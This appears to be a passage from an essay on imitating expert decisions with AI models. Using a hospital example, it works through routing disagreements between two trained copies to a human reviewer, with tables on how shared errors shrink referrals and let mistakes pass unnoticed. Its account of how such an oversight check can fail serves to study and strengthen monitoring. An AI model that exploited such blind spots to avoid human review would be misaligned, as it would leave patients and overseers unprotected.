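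Yuan suggests modeling the conflicts behind experts' decisions. In this framework, an expert interprets a situation through tensions between commitments, such as efficiency and craftsmanship. By repeatedly settling these tensions, the expert develops stable priorities that guide action. For example, one jade carver might follow a crack as a natural feature, while another removes it as a defect. In a simplified simulation with 12 kinds of stone, two such carvers took different actions 68% of the time. Yuan presents this as an illustration. It isn't evidence about real carvers, because the simulation gave the two carvers different priorities from the start.

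Still, a hospital could apply the idea by asking nurses what reasons they saw for deciding the other way. A nurse might say, "ward's full, numbers fine, but I don't like that color." This shows where the nurse stopped following the argument for sending the patient home. An explanation copy needs to learn where to stop so that it doesn't take such arguments too far.

### Sending disagreements to a person

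The hospital could also train an action copy and an explanation copy separately, and have a person decide whenever the two disagree. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, 950 with familiar cases and 50 with unfamiliar ones. The action copy gets 2% of the familiar cases and 30% of the unfamiliar ones wrong. The explanation copy gets 4% of the familiar cases and 10% of the unfamiliar ones wrong.

If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly one copy is wrong about an unfamiliar patient is

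$$0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.1=0.34$$

so about 17 of the 50 unfamiliar cases go to a person. The chance that both are wrong is $0.3\times0.1=0.03$. Since there are only two possible decisions, two wrong copies always agree, and nobody notices the mistake. The same calculation for familiar patients completes the table.

| Expected number of cases | Familiar (950) | Unfamiliar (50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
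| Action copy is wrong | 19 | 15 | 34 |
| Explanation copy is wrong | 38 | 5 | 43 |
| Copies disagree, so a person decides | 55.5 | 17 | about 72 |
| Both are wrong, so the error passes unnoticed | 0.8 | 1.5 | about 2 |

A person could reduce the errors from 34 or 43 to about 2 by reviewing about 7% of the patients, assuming they got every referred case right. If they got 10% of those cases wrong, that would add about 7 errors, more than the copies let through.

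If the hospital could reliably recognize unfamiliar patients, it could instead use the action copy for familiar patients and the explanation copy for the others. That would result in 19 + 5 = 24 errors without taking up anyone's time. Comparing the copies is more useful when nobody knows beforehand which patients are unfamiliar.

However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Both copies learned from the same nurse, so they may repeat the same mistakes. They may also have started from the same language model, or lack the same information about a patient. Some patients are simply hard to judge. If $S$ is the number of errors the copies share, then the number of referrals is

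$$34+43-2S$$

because each shared error removes one error by each copy from the cases where they disagree. The copies can share at most 19 errors on familiar patients and 5 on unfamiliar ones.

| How much the errors overlap | Cases referred | Errors that pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| As much as chance predicts | about 72 | about 2 |
| Half the maximum | 53 | 12 |
| The maximum | 29 | 24 |

With the maximum overlap, the hospital pays a person to review 29 cases and still misses as many errors as it would by using the better copy for each kind of patient. As the copies share more errors, they disagree less often, so an overseer might mistake the falling referral rate for improvement. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by assuming that a true model of the nurse is always among those their imitator compares. Two trained copies may not include a true model, and even a true model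 would repeat the nurse's own mistakes.

The hospital can reduce the overlap by training the copies on different nurses' records and starting from different base models. It should also have a person check a random sample of the cases where the copies agree. A sample of 50 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one shared error if the copies' errors overlapped as much as possible, but only about an 11% chance if the errors were independent. Finding several shared errors would therefore be a strong sign that the copies tended to make the same mistakes.
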